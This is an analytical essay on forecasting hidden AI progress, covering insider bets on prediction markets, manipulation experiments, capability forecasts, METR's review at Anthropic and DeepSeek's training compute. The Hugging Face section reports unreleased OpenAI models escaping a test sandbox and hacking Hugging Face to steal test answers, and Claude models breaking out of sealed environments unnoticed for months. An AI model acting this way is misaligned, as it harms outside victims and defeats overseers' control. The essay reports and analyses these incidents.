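The group says that a high success rate does not prove insider trading, because the public may simply have misjudged the odds. Many longshot bets on Donald Trump won in 2024 because prediction markets had underestimated him, and nobody could have had inside knowledge of how millions of people would vote. By contrast, a limited number of officers and officials know about military decisions beforehand.

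Two other factors probably explain part of the 52%. First, many military contracts depend on the same few events. If traders underestimate the chance of one attack on Iran, longshots on a dozen related contracts can all win together, so thousands of bets may depend on far fewer independent events. Second, some late winners may have reacted quickly to news rather than known a secret. The group notes that high-frequency traders exploit the gap between an event and the official close of its market.

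The group's follow-up, *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), examined 78,496 longshot bets from 12,355 wallets to try to separate likely insiders from professionals. The researchers called wallets "Orcas" if they bet on only one or two types of market and won at least 75% of their longshots. They found 152 Orcas in military markets, with combined winnings of more than $8 million. According to the group's announcement, *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, more than half of the Orcas placed their first longshot within two days of opening an account.

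The announcement also reports that Orcas earned an average return of 132%, while high-volume traders and bots lost slightly. This adds little evidence, because the researchers had selected the Orcas for winning. Some wallets would win this often by luck. If all 12,355 had placed four independent bets with a 14% chance each, about 120 would have won at least three. How quickly Orcas started betting is better evidence, because it was not part of the definition, but a lucky beginner who bets once and leaves would look much the same.

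Professional traders seem to take these wallets seriously. Around the attacks on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, high-volume traders and bots moved heavily into positions that Orcas had already taken. They may have copied the Orcas or reacted a little later to the same news. Some bots are designed to detect apparent insider bets, so at least some copying is likely. David Szakonyi, who co-founded the group, warns that if traders can follow such bets as they happen, foreign militaries and intelligence agencies can too.

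The US Justice Department has charged a soldier with using classified information to profit from prediction markets and a Google employee with insider trading. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that Israel has indicted two bettors accused of using military secrets. These few cases make it much harder to dismiss all the well-timed bets as luck, but we can't infer from them what share of the Orcas are insiders.

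### How early the signals came

For someone trying to forecast hidden AI progress, a signal's value depends on how early it comes and what it is about.

| Case | When the signal appeared | What it could tell an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium shares | In the two months before the bomb test, partly after a newspaper had named the metal | Which of a few known materials the bomb used |
| Coup authorisations | Within days of the secret decision, often weeks or months before the coup | Very little, unless the outsider already knew the date of the decision |
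| OpenAI's browser | In the last 40 hours | That the launch was close |
| Military contracts | Most clearly in the last 12 hours | That an attack was probably about to happen |

The newer cases have produced clear signals, but only at the last moment. Twelve hours' warning of an air strike could save lives, whereas learning about a browser 40 hours early helps few people besides traders and competitors, since the company was going to announce it anyway. A launch date is also weak evidence of a product's abilities, because a company can release a modest model early and keep a much better one for itself.

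Prediction markets tend to attract bets on dates because anyone can check when something happened and narrow dates pay well. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective compared 56 contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025. A "yes" share cost an average of 10 cents for contracts that named a particular day and 43 cents for those that covered more than a week. At those prices, a winning $1,000 bet made a profit of $9,000 in the first case and about $1,325 in the second, so someone who knows the exact day will choose the narrow contract.

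Insiders also have reasons to bet late. Companies change their plans, so an employee who bets six months before a launch may lose even with accurate information. An early bet also ties up money for longer and gives investigators more time to notice it. These reasons probably explain some of the late betting, although in some cases managers may not have settled the date until the last few days.

A secret capability is harder to bet on because a contract on what an unreleased model can do cannot pay out unless someone eventually publishes the answer. A contract on which company will lead a public ranking in six months would come closer, since an employee who had seen a strong internal model could profit from it, but its price would also reflect guesses about release plans and competitors. Share prices can in principle reflect capabilities without any such contract, but in the best-known AI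 case, Nvidia's shares fell over DeepSeek's model only after DeepSeek had published it. None of the suspicious bets that WIRED describes revealed what a hidden model could do.

### Rules against insider trading

Prediction market companies used to be fairly open about wanting insiders to trade. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, told Axios in 2025 that it was "cool" that the site gave people a financial incentive to reveal information. By early 2026 at least one large platform, Polymarket's competitor Kalshi, had changed its attitude. It announced that it had fined an editor of the YouTuber MrBeast's videos $20,000 and suspended him from the platform for two years. He had bet about $4,000 on markets about the videos, with almost perfect success, according to Fortune (2026). Kalshi also banned a political candidate who had traded on his own campaign, and reported several cases to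 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the United States.

Polymarket is harder to police. Its global site doesn't require customers to identify themselves, and when the Anti-Corruption Data Collective tried to trace the Orcas' money, it ran into intermediate wallets that pool many users' funds. Investigators with subpoenas could get further, but only slowly. Szakonyi and Hornsby, introducing *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, argue that enforcement against individuals takes months while copycats act immediately, so only a ban on the riskiest types of market would work. The Collective has urged the CFTC to put a stop to betting on war.

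If such rules kept every insider out, prices would reflect only what the public could work out. For AI launches, the lost information seems minor so far, because insiders appear to have revealed mainly dates that companies were about to announce. The loss could be larger if employees would otherwise have bet months ahead on important capabilities, but there is little evidence that they do. Insiders also drive others away. People who study AI progress carefully have little reason to trade against someone who already knows the answer, and if they leave, prices lose their information too.

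Partial enforcement, by contrast, may stop an employee who fears dismissal from trading, while a foreign agent or a criminal carries on. The remaining insiders have more reason to split their bets among several wallets and to wait until the last hours. Insider bets would then be fewer and harder to recognise, and a larger share of the apparent ones might be fakes.

Most of the historical evidence from share prices dates from when insider trading rules were weaker. Newhard notes that the lithium case came 12 years before the 1966 American court ruling that barred people from trading on inside information. Similar secrets may now move share prices less, or later.

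An organisation can avoid some of these problems by running an internal market to gather what its employees know, as the American intelligence agencies did with their classified market. But such a market doesn't help outsiders who are trying to find out what the organisation is hiding.

### False trades

Traders can mislead a market that reacts to insiders by pretending to be insiders themselves. In 2003 the US government cancelled a planned Policy Analysis Market on political events, partly because critics feared that terrorists would trade to draw attention away from their real targets, although the market would not have offered bets on the place or time of attacks. Markets on AI could be manipulated in a similar way. A company could buy contracts against an early launch to make competitors relax, or a state could bet that its covert project does not exist.

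The usual reply to concerns about manipulation is that if someone pushes a price too low, better-informed traders can profit by buying until it recovers. Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested this in a laboratory market in 2006. They gave some participants a reason to distort the price and found that these manipulators could not make it less accurate, because the other traders adjusted the prices at which they were willing to trade. Hanson and Oprea later argued that manipulators can improve accuracy, because their bad bets let traders who find out the truth earn more.

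This argument holds only if somebody can find out the truth and is free to trade on it. In experimental markets, researchers give traders the information, typically about something simple such as the number of balls in an urn. In a market on a secret laboratory, the only well-informed traders may be the people hiding it.

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger test on real questions, many of them about AI. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they selected 817 Manifold markets and randomly assigned each to one of three groups. They bought "yes" shares in one group until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought "no" shares in another until it fell by 5 points, and left the third alone. Because the assignment was random, any lasting difference between the groups had to come from the trades.

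The initial gap of 10 points between the "yes" and "no" groups shrank to about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. So after two months, other traders had undone less than half of the manipulation. Moving a market cost at most 200 units of Manifold's currency, or about $2, because the researchers excluded any market that would have cost more.

The researchers chose fairly small markets, averaging 27 traders, where winners could only give their earnings to charity. A follow-up on 110 markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars produced similar results. The researchers moved each price by 4 points, at an average cost of about $16. The gap between the groups shrank over six days, perhaps faster than in the main experiment, but did not disappear. Neither test shows what would happen in a market with millions of dollars at stake, where more traders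 would be watching but would also have to spend more to move the price back.

Prices recovered faster in busy markets. They also seemed to recover faster when Metaculus had a forecast on the same question. After a week the gap was 5.3 points in markets with a Metaculus forecast and 7.7 in the others, though the evidence for this difference is weaker. Rasooly and Rozzi explain it with a model in which a trader who has no other source of probabilities learns partly from the market price. A false price then changes her beliefs, so she has less reason to correct it. If everyone in the model adopts the market's probability, the price never recovers. A contract on a covert AI project would be especially vulnerable, because it would probably have few traders and few independent estimates to compare it with.

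The experiments used small, single trades. Someone trying to deceive a market could trade repeatedly, or could open a dozen new wallets and bet heavily on an unlikely outcome just before a deadline, which is the pattern professionals now look for. Matching the browser cluster would cost at most about $309,000, which is very little for a government or a large AI company. Traders who copied these bets might then move the price further with their own money.

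Such a trick should stop working if the bets keep losing, because traders will learn to ignore new wallets. But someone who controls the secret can also place accurate bets. A company could use a wallet to bet correctly on several real launch dates, then use the wallet's reputation once to support a false date, much as a spy agency feeds an enemy accurate reports before a false one. If the false bet concerned a secret project that never came to light, the wallet could keep its good record.

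## Forecasting what AI companies have built but not released

Besides betting on launch dates, people forecast what AI models will be able to do, usually by predicting the best score any model will reach on a public test by a certain date. Their record on published models is the natural starting point, because someone who misjudges public progress will probably misjudge hidden progress too.

### Forecasts of published results

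Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They predicted scores on three tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). They also predicted when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review by the tournament's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the probabilities that the superforecasters and the experts had assigned to the actual results.

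| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the figures for the three tests are the probabilities forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the real one, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average only about 50%. Both groups' forecasts were still far too low. However, the same general improvement in language models drove all four results, so they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be.

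Although the experts were more accurate on AI, the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025, which included ones on climate technology and nuclear weapons. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The program may have done well because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

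Forecasts in a later survey were much more accurate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed 421 people's predictions of how AI would score on five tests by the end of 2025.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
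| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

These forecasters were looking one year ahead instead of three, and had two more years of rapid progress to learn from. They were also a different group. Most had heard of the survey through the AI Digest, which ran it, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. People who expect fast progress will look skilful in a year when progress is fast, so their success is only moderate evidence that forecasting has improved.

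The forecasting error on Cybench is the most relevant to hidden models. Some respondents didn't extend the existing trend, but many also expected companies to withhold high hacking scores because publishing them would attract scrutiny. Their forecasts combined a belief about ability with a belief about disclosure, and it's impossible to tell from a single number which belief was wrong. For example, a respondent who expected models to reach 80% but forecast a best published score of 60% would have been wrong mainly about what companies would publish.

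### Wrong pace or wrong starting point

A forecaster can underestimate a company's next model by misjudging the pace of progress, or by not knowing that the company already has something better than the public has seen. Telling these errors apart requires knowing what the company had on the day of the forecast, which outsiders rarely find out.

One question in the 2025 survey does allow it, although that question was about revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year. The true figure was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much. The survey had supplied a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was partly out of date. Epoch AI puts the figure at the end of 2024 nearer $6.4 billion. If respondents worked from the survey's figure, they expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, while it grew about 4.75-fold. In that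 case, the outdated starting figure made the forecast too low by a factor of about 1.36, and underestimating growth made it too low by a factor of about 1.40. These multiply to 1.9, so each error contributed about half.

If a company always releases a model four months after finishing it, a forecaster can predict its public models by extending the public trend, without knowing what is in the laboratory, because the delay affects every release equally. The delay matters when the question is about the laboratory's own models, or when the delay or the pace of progress changes. For example, if scores on a measure of ability double every six months, a four-month delay means the best internal model scores about 1.6 times as high as the best public one. If the pace then doubles, the same delay increases that ratio to about 2.5, and outsiders see no change in the pace for the first four months.

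The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others, faced the starting-point problem in spring 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's eighth set of questions, answered between 20 April and 11 May. One question was about a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's work, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. The best published figure was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5.

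On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months. Someone who started from the Mythos score and assumed the same pace would have predicted more than six hours, so not having that score roughly halved the forecast. This assumes that Mythos did not already account for most of the year's progress. The question doesn't close until the end of December, but the panel's medians looked too low within three weeks of the survey's opening.

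### Olympiad gold and 722 manuscripts

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the olympiad gold standard in July 2025 with unreleased models, and announced it within days of the contest. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast, made in 2022, was wrong about the pace of progress. It was not a failure to detect hidden models, because those models did not yet exist. A forecast made in June 2025 would have better tested whether outsiders could guess what the companies had already built.

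The mathematics results of 2026 came with more warning. That summer, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing open problems and credited them to an internal model called Astra (Center for AI Safety, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 8 September, according to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI used an unreleased model to resolve a question about the equations of fluid flow that had carried a $1 million prize since 2000. On 6 October, it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

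By early September, anyone following the news knew that OpenAI had an unreleased system that could do research mathematics, but not how often it succeeded. Ten published results could have come from 20 attempts or from 20,000, which would imply very different success rates on the next thousand problems. The October release included a rough number of attempts. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that it made progress on about 9% of them.

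The manuscripts are hard to score as a forecasting failure because the crowd probably never recorded a number to compare them with. People naturally ask whether a particular famous problem will be solved, but few would think to ask how many open problems one company will settle in a day. So we can't tell from the October case whether the crowd misjudged the trend or didn't know what OpenAI already had.

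### The attack on Hugging Face

Companies had chosen to announce all of those results, but in July 2026 an unreleased model came to light through a security breach. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agent's actions but did not know whose model was behind them. Five days later, OpenAI said that the attackers were its own models, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and an "even more capable" unreleased model.

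OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with their safeguards removed, in a sandbox meant to cut them off from the internet. According to the Center for AI Safety, the models escaped the sandbox and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Nobody had told them to do this, and they had been out for several days before OpenAI noticed.

Large AI companies nearly always have a better model in testing, so it was hardly a surprise that OpenAI did. A forecaster would have learned more from the evidence of the unreleased model's hacking ability, but that evidence is hard to interpret because a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. The attack does not show how much the unreleased model added, or what GPT-5.6 Sol could have done alone without its safeguards.

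The events that followed showed that companies can also be unaware of what their own models have done. Anthropic searched for similar incidents and found that several Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed test environments, as early as April, and that it had not known for about three months. An outsider who had read every memo at Anthropic would still have underestimated the probability of such an escape. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found early signals it had missed, and that Meta disclosed real-world hacking by its models during tests.

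Linch argues in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* that OpenAI probably felt forced to disclose the incident because Hugging Face had gone public. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't establish the motive. Anthropic's disclosure is some evidence that companies will volunteer such incidents, but it came when everyone was looking for them. If Linch is right, the known incidents are a biased sample, made up largely of those in which a victim noticed and complained.

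The attack also affected later forecasts. In August OpenAI was delaying the release of Astra while it reviewed its safety practices. A delay like this widens the gap between internal and public models without undoing the research already done. Someone extrapolating from public releases through that summer would have inferred that progress at OpenAI was slowing just as its internal results in mathematics were speeding up.

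### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, stated in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Mathematicians had long regarded it as the most famous open problem in their field. It is a better test than the October manuscripts because many people had named it in advance as a sign of very advanced AI, so nobody can object that the company picked it afterwards from a long list of attempts.

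Metaculus forecasts of when the Riemann Hypothesis would be proved were poor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the crowd still expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and in 2035 just before the proof was announced. Many people on the platform rarely update their forecasts, so attentive forecasters probably expected it somewhat earlier, but not in 2026.

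Small markets on Manifold were no better. In October 2025, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* stood at 86% for no proof and 11% for a proof involving AI. Its rules require publication in a prestigious journal, so it could stay open long after mathematicians have accepted the proof. That December, *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 5%. Because Anthropic found the first proof, that forecast should earn an excellent Brier score of 0.0025, even though the traders may have been as surprised as everyone else. Both markets had 25 traders or fewer, so neither price is strong evidence of what well-informed people believed.

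Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published on 10 August, had given a public hint by describing an unreleased research version of Claude's attempt at the problem. Claude failed, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie where the hypothesis predicts they all lie, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the problem as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". This was defensible as a statement about the mathematics, since the new bound is not a step in any obvious proof. But the announcement was also evidence that this model was much more likely than the public ones to solve the problem soon, because it had made the largest advance in decades on a related question after one employee's casual challenge.

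Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid.

The dates in Alpöge's letter help separate the two kinds of error. His timeline begins with a mathematical result that OpenAI published on 6 October and ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. In July, when the crowd expected a proof in the 2040s, no secret proof existed. The forecasters underestimated either how good the internal models already were or how fast they would improve, and the dates are not enough to tell which. By mid-November the crowd was also unaware of a finished proof, but it stayed secret for only about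 four days. Most of the error must have come earlier, and part of it had nothing to do with secrecy, because the October result was public.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford posted an exchange that shows the same mistake more clearly. Someone asked Claude for the probability of a proof within a 40-day window, and it answered 0.05%, adding that anything above 0.5% would be "badly miscalibrated". If the Metaculus crowd had thought a proof equally likely to arrive at any time, its median of 2035 would have implied a bit under 1% for such a window, so Claude was far more confident that no proof would arrive than even that slow-moving forecast. Claude later said its biggest error was not treating the question itself as evidence that the proof might already exist.

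The fact that someone is asking a question can itself be evidence of a secret. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.8% chance of a proof in the next 40 days, and people are 20 times as likely to ask about one if word of it has got out. Being asked should then raise the estimate to about 14%. The factor of 20 is invented, and it would be close to 1 on a platform that routinely posts such questions. But a sudden, oddly specific question about a company's unreleased model deserves some weight, as do new bets on an unlikely launch date.

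Within a week of the announcement, a real-money market on whether someone would settle P versus NP, another famous problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low and the new one is an overreaction. Nobody can score the new forecast yet, but forecasters who have just missed a hidden ability may go on to overestimate what is hidden, as analysts did with Iraq's weapons after missing them in 1990.

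### METR inside Anthropic

If much of the error comes from not knowing about internal models, people with access to them should forecast better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, comes closest to testing this.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on site at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and saw test scores for released and unreleased models, as well as data on training compute, staffing and the company's use of AI. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. It did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves (Lorica, *AI Is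 Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR was therefore largely checking the company's numbers rather than producing its own.

Even so, this was far more than evaluators usually get. For its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had relied mainly on 212 test scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the published summary.

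METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests showed a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to such tests than its competitors' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

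Access to unreleased models seems to have changed minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The scores of unreleased models made it much harder to argue, as one could from public models alone, that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

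But secrecy doesn't explain the whole gap. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in a public document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz, who had no inside access, was not surprised by METR's result and thinks others should have believed what the companies were already saying. But others had a fair reason for doubt, because a company may gain customers and investors by appearing to accelerate. Its word alone is therefore weak evidence, and METR's assessment was useful partly because it made an existing claim credible.

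Anyone who repeats the comparison of public and internal models also has to date them consistently. Suppose progress is steady and each model is released four months after it is finished. If an analyst uses release dates for the older models and the completion date for the newest, the last 12 months will appear to contain 16 months of progress, a false speed-up of 1.33 times.

### What Anthropic removed

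Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers speed up. METR kept the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The explanation is plausible, since details of successful training methods are valuable, and the redactions do not look designed to hide bad news, because the main conclusion was itself bad news. But they leave outside forecasters able to accept or discount that conclusion, not improve on it. Readers who improved on the conclusions of classified American reports could see the evidence, whereas most of the evidence here is missing. Georgy Flerov's method of drawing inferences from what is missing helps a little, because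 the table identifies the sensitive topics. But a company would probably hide its analysis of bottlenecks whether or not it had found serious ones, so that redaction reveals little.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public text of Anthropic's August report with the private version that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and considered this more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

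The public sentence was probably accurate, but it left out information that outside forecasters needed. METR's later figures are consistent with the sentence, because if progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace about 1.8 times. But a reader could reasonably take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3, and a forecaster who started from 1.3 would have had a poor basis for predicting the next year.

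METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. METR had also reviewed the company's February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before automating it fully (METR 2026).

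The assessment is good evidence that access changes what careful people believe about a company, but METR's estimate could still be wrong. No later event will show whether the speed-up in October 2026 was 1.4 or 2, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. METR's staff and similar people without access could help test whether access also makes forecasts more accurate by predicting the scores of models that Anthropic later releases.

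### Disclosure that would help forecasters

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), judges that outsiders' estimates of how far a company has automated its research, based on indirect signals, will be far less reliable than the company's own monitoring. This is an opinion, not a measurement, but the Anthropic case supports it.

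Stricter disclosure rules for AI companies would help forecasters only if the information became public. Linch proposes outside auditors for internal models, mandatory logs, reports of serious incidents and openness about capabilities. Auditors and private logs could make the models safer without giving forecasters any new information. Mandatory incident reports would make the absence of a report better evidence that no incident had occurred, but they would not reveal incidents that the company itself had missed, as Anthropic did from April.

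Regular publication of internal test scores would do the most to correct a wrong starting point, but companies have the most reason to resist it because rivals would see the scores too. A less demanding rule would require a company to state, only when it releases a model, when training finished and what scores the model had reached by then. This would reveal almost nothing about current work, but over a few years it would show how long each company holds its models back and whether the delay is growing. Researchers could then check old forecasts against what existed when people made them.

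## Estimating an undisclosed training run: the dispute over DeepSeek

DeepSeek published an unusual amount of detail about how it trained its V3 model, but people still argued for months about whether to believe it. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published in late December 2024, gives the size of the model, the amount of text it was trained on, the number and type of chips, and the hours they ran. Anyone can use these numbers to estimate the size of the training run in two ways and compare the results.

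### Two ways to count operations

One method starts from the model and its data. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To process one token, it does about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. So:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

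V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, because it sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model, called experts. Only these active parameters count towards the compute estimate. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give a figure 18 times as large.

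The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × hours × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run reaches. Chips lose a lot of time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database of AI models, puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30% to 50%.

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same computing speed but slower connections between chips. It reported 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, the main phase, which is about 54 days on that cluster. An H800 can do at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the chips could have done at most about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. The first method's estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ is about 35% of this, well within the normal range.

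The run was slow compared with the chips' peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips can process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Epoch AI checked V3's figures against an 8-bit peak in early 2025, assuming a slower version of the H800, and got a utilisation of only 23%. It concluded that the real puzzle was why the run had been so expensive. It attributed this to the huge amounts of data the chips have to exchange because V3's experts are spread across many of them. Done naively, that exchange alone could have taken longer than the whole run did.

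### What the agreement establishes

The two methods agree only in a limited sense, because nobody measured utilisation separately. The 35% is the value that makes the second result equal the first, so the check is whether 35% is plausible. This check would have exposed a large lie, because if DeepSeek had reported a tenth of the hours it did, its chips would have had to run faster than their maximum speed, even with 8-bit arithmetic.

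Anyone can count V3's parameters because DeepSeek published the model's weights, but the figures for tokens and GPU hours rest on the company's word. If DeepSeek had reported half the true number for both, the methods would still have agreed and would not have exposed the lie. Epoch AI thought this implausible because the reported 14.8 trillion tokens is in line with other models of V3's size. Some sceptics pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice the compute and did worse on tests. Epoch AI attributed this mostly to V3's better design, which DeepSeek had described publicly and which Llama lacked.

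DeepSeek's published figures for V3, even if accurate, cover only one successful run. Its report put the model's full training, including the short stages after pre-training, at 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The report states that this total excludes earlier research and trial experiments, and it also leaves out failures. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* quotes a Chinese news report that the company had a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025, while working on V3's successor. Nobody could use the successor's published figures to work out how much that failure cost.

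The calculations also don't show how many chips a company owns. If DeepSeek had 10,000 H800s, they could supply about 88 million chip-hours a year, and training V3 would have used about 3% of that. V3's published figures would look the same whether the company owned 2,048 chips or 50,000, so they provide almost no evidence for one claim over the other (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

### Fifty thousand chips

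The best-known challenge to DeepSeek's story came on 31 January 2025 from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800, and shared them with its parent, High-Flyer. They put the cost of all DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion and of operating them at $944 million. They compared quoting $6 million as the price of V3 to quoting one line of a bill of materials as the price of the product.

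Patel and colleagues had decent evidence that DeepSeek had spent far more than $6 million. High-Flyer had bought its A100s before the United States restricted exports of such chips. DeepSeek had boasted in job adverts of access to tens of thousands of chips with no limits on use. A team had spent several months developing one of V3's memory-saving techniques. But none of this showed that the number of chips was 50,000 rather than, say, 20,000. For that figure, Patel and colleagues relied on their firm's own model of chip supply.

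The total of 50,000 also mixes very different chips. Patel and colleagues thought about 10,000 were H800s and 10,000 were H100s, with many more H20s on order. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with later export rules, has about 15% of an H100's peak speed. If the other 30,000 chips were all H20s, the whole stock would be equivalent to roughly 24,500 H100s. Some commentators had described the total as 50,000 H100s, and Patel and colleagues corrected them.

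Most of such a stock could have been legal. Patel and colleagues thought it was so large mainly because export controls had lagged behind the chips. The serious accusation was that DeepSeek had 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia couldn't sell to China. American officials also suspected DeepSeek of having unauthorised H100s, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

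### What the Nature paper disclosed

Patel and colleagues also made a claim that was easier to test, about R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek had built from V3. DeepSeek didn't say in its January paper on R1 how much compute the extra training took. Patel and colleagues argued that the company left the number out deliberately, because it would have shown that DeepSeek had more chips than it admitted.

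In September 2025 DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in *Nature* and disclosed that training R1 had cost $294,000 on 512 H800s. A less reliable web article, *China's AI Model Lands on Nature Cover!*, divides the training time into 198 hours for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and 80 hours for R1 itself. At $2 per chip-hour, running 512 chips for that long would cost about $285,000, close enough to the disclosed total to make the breakdown believable.

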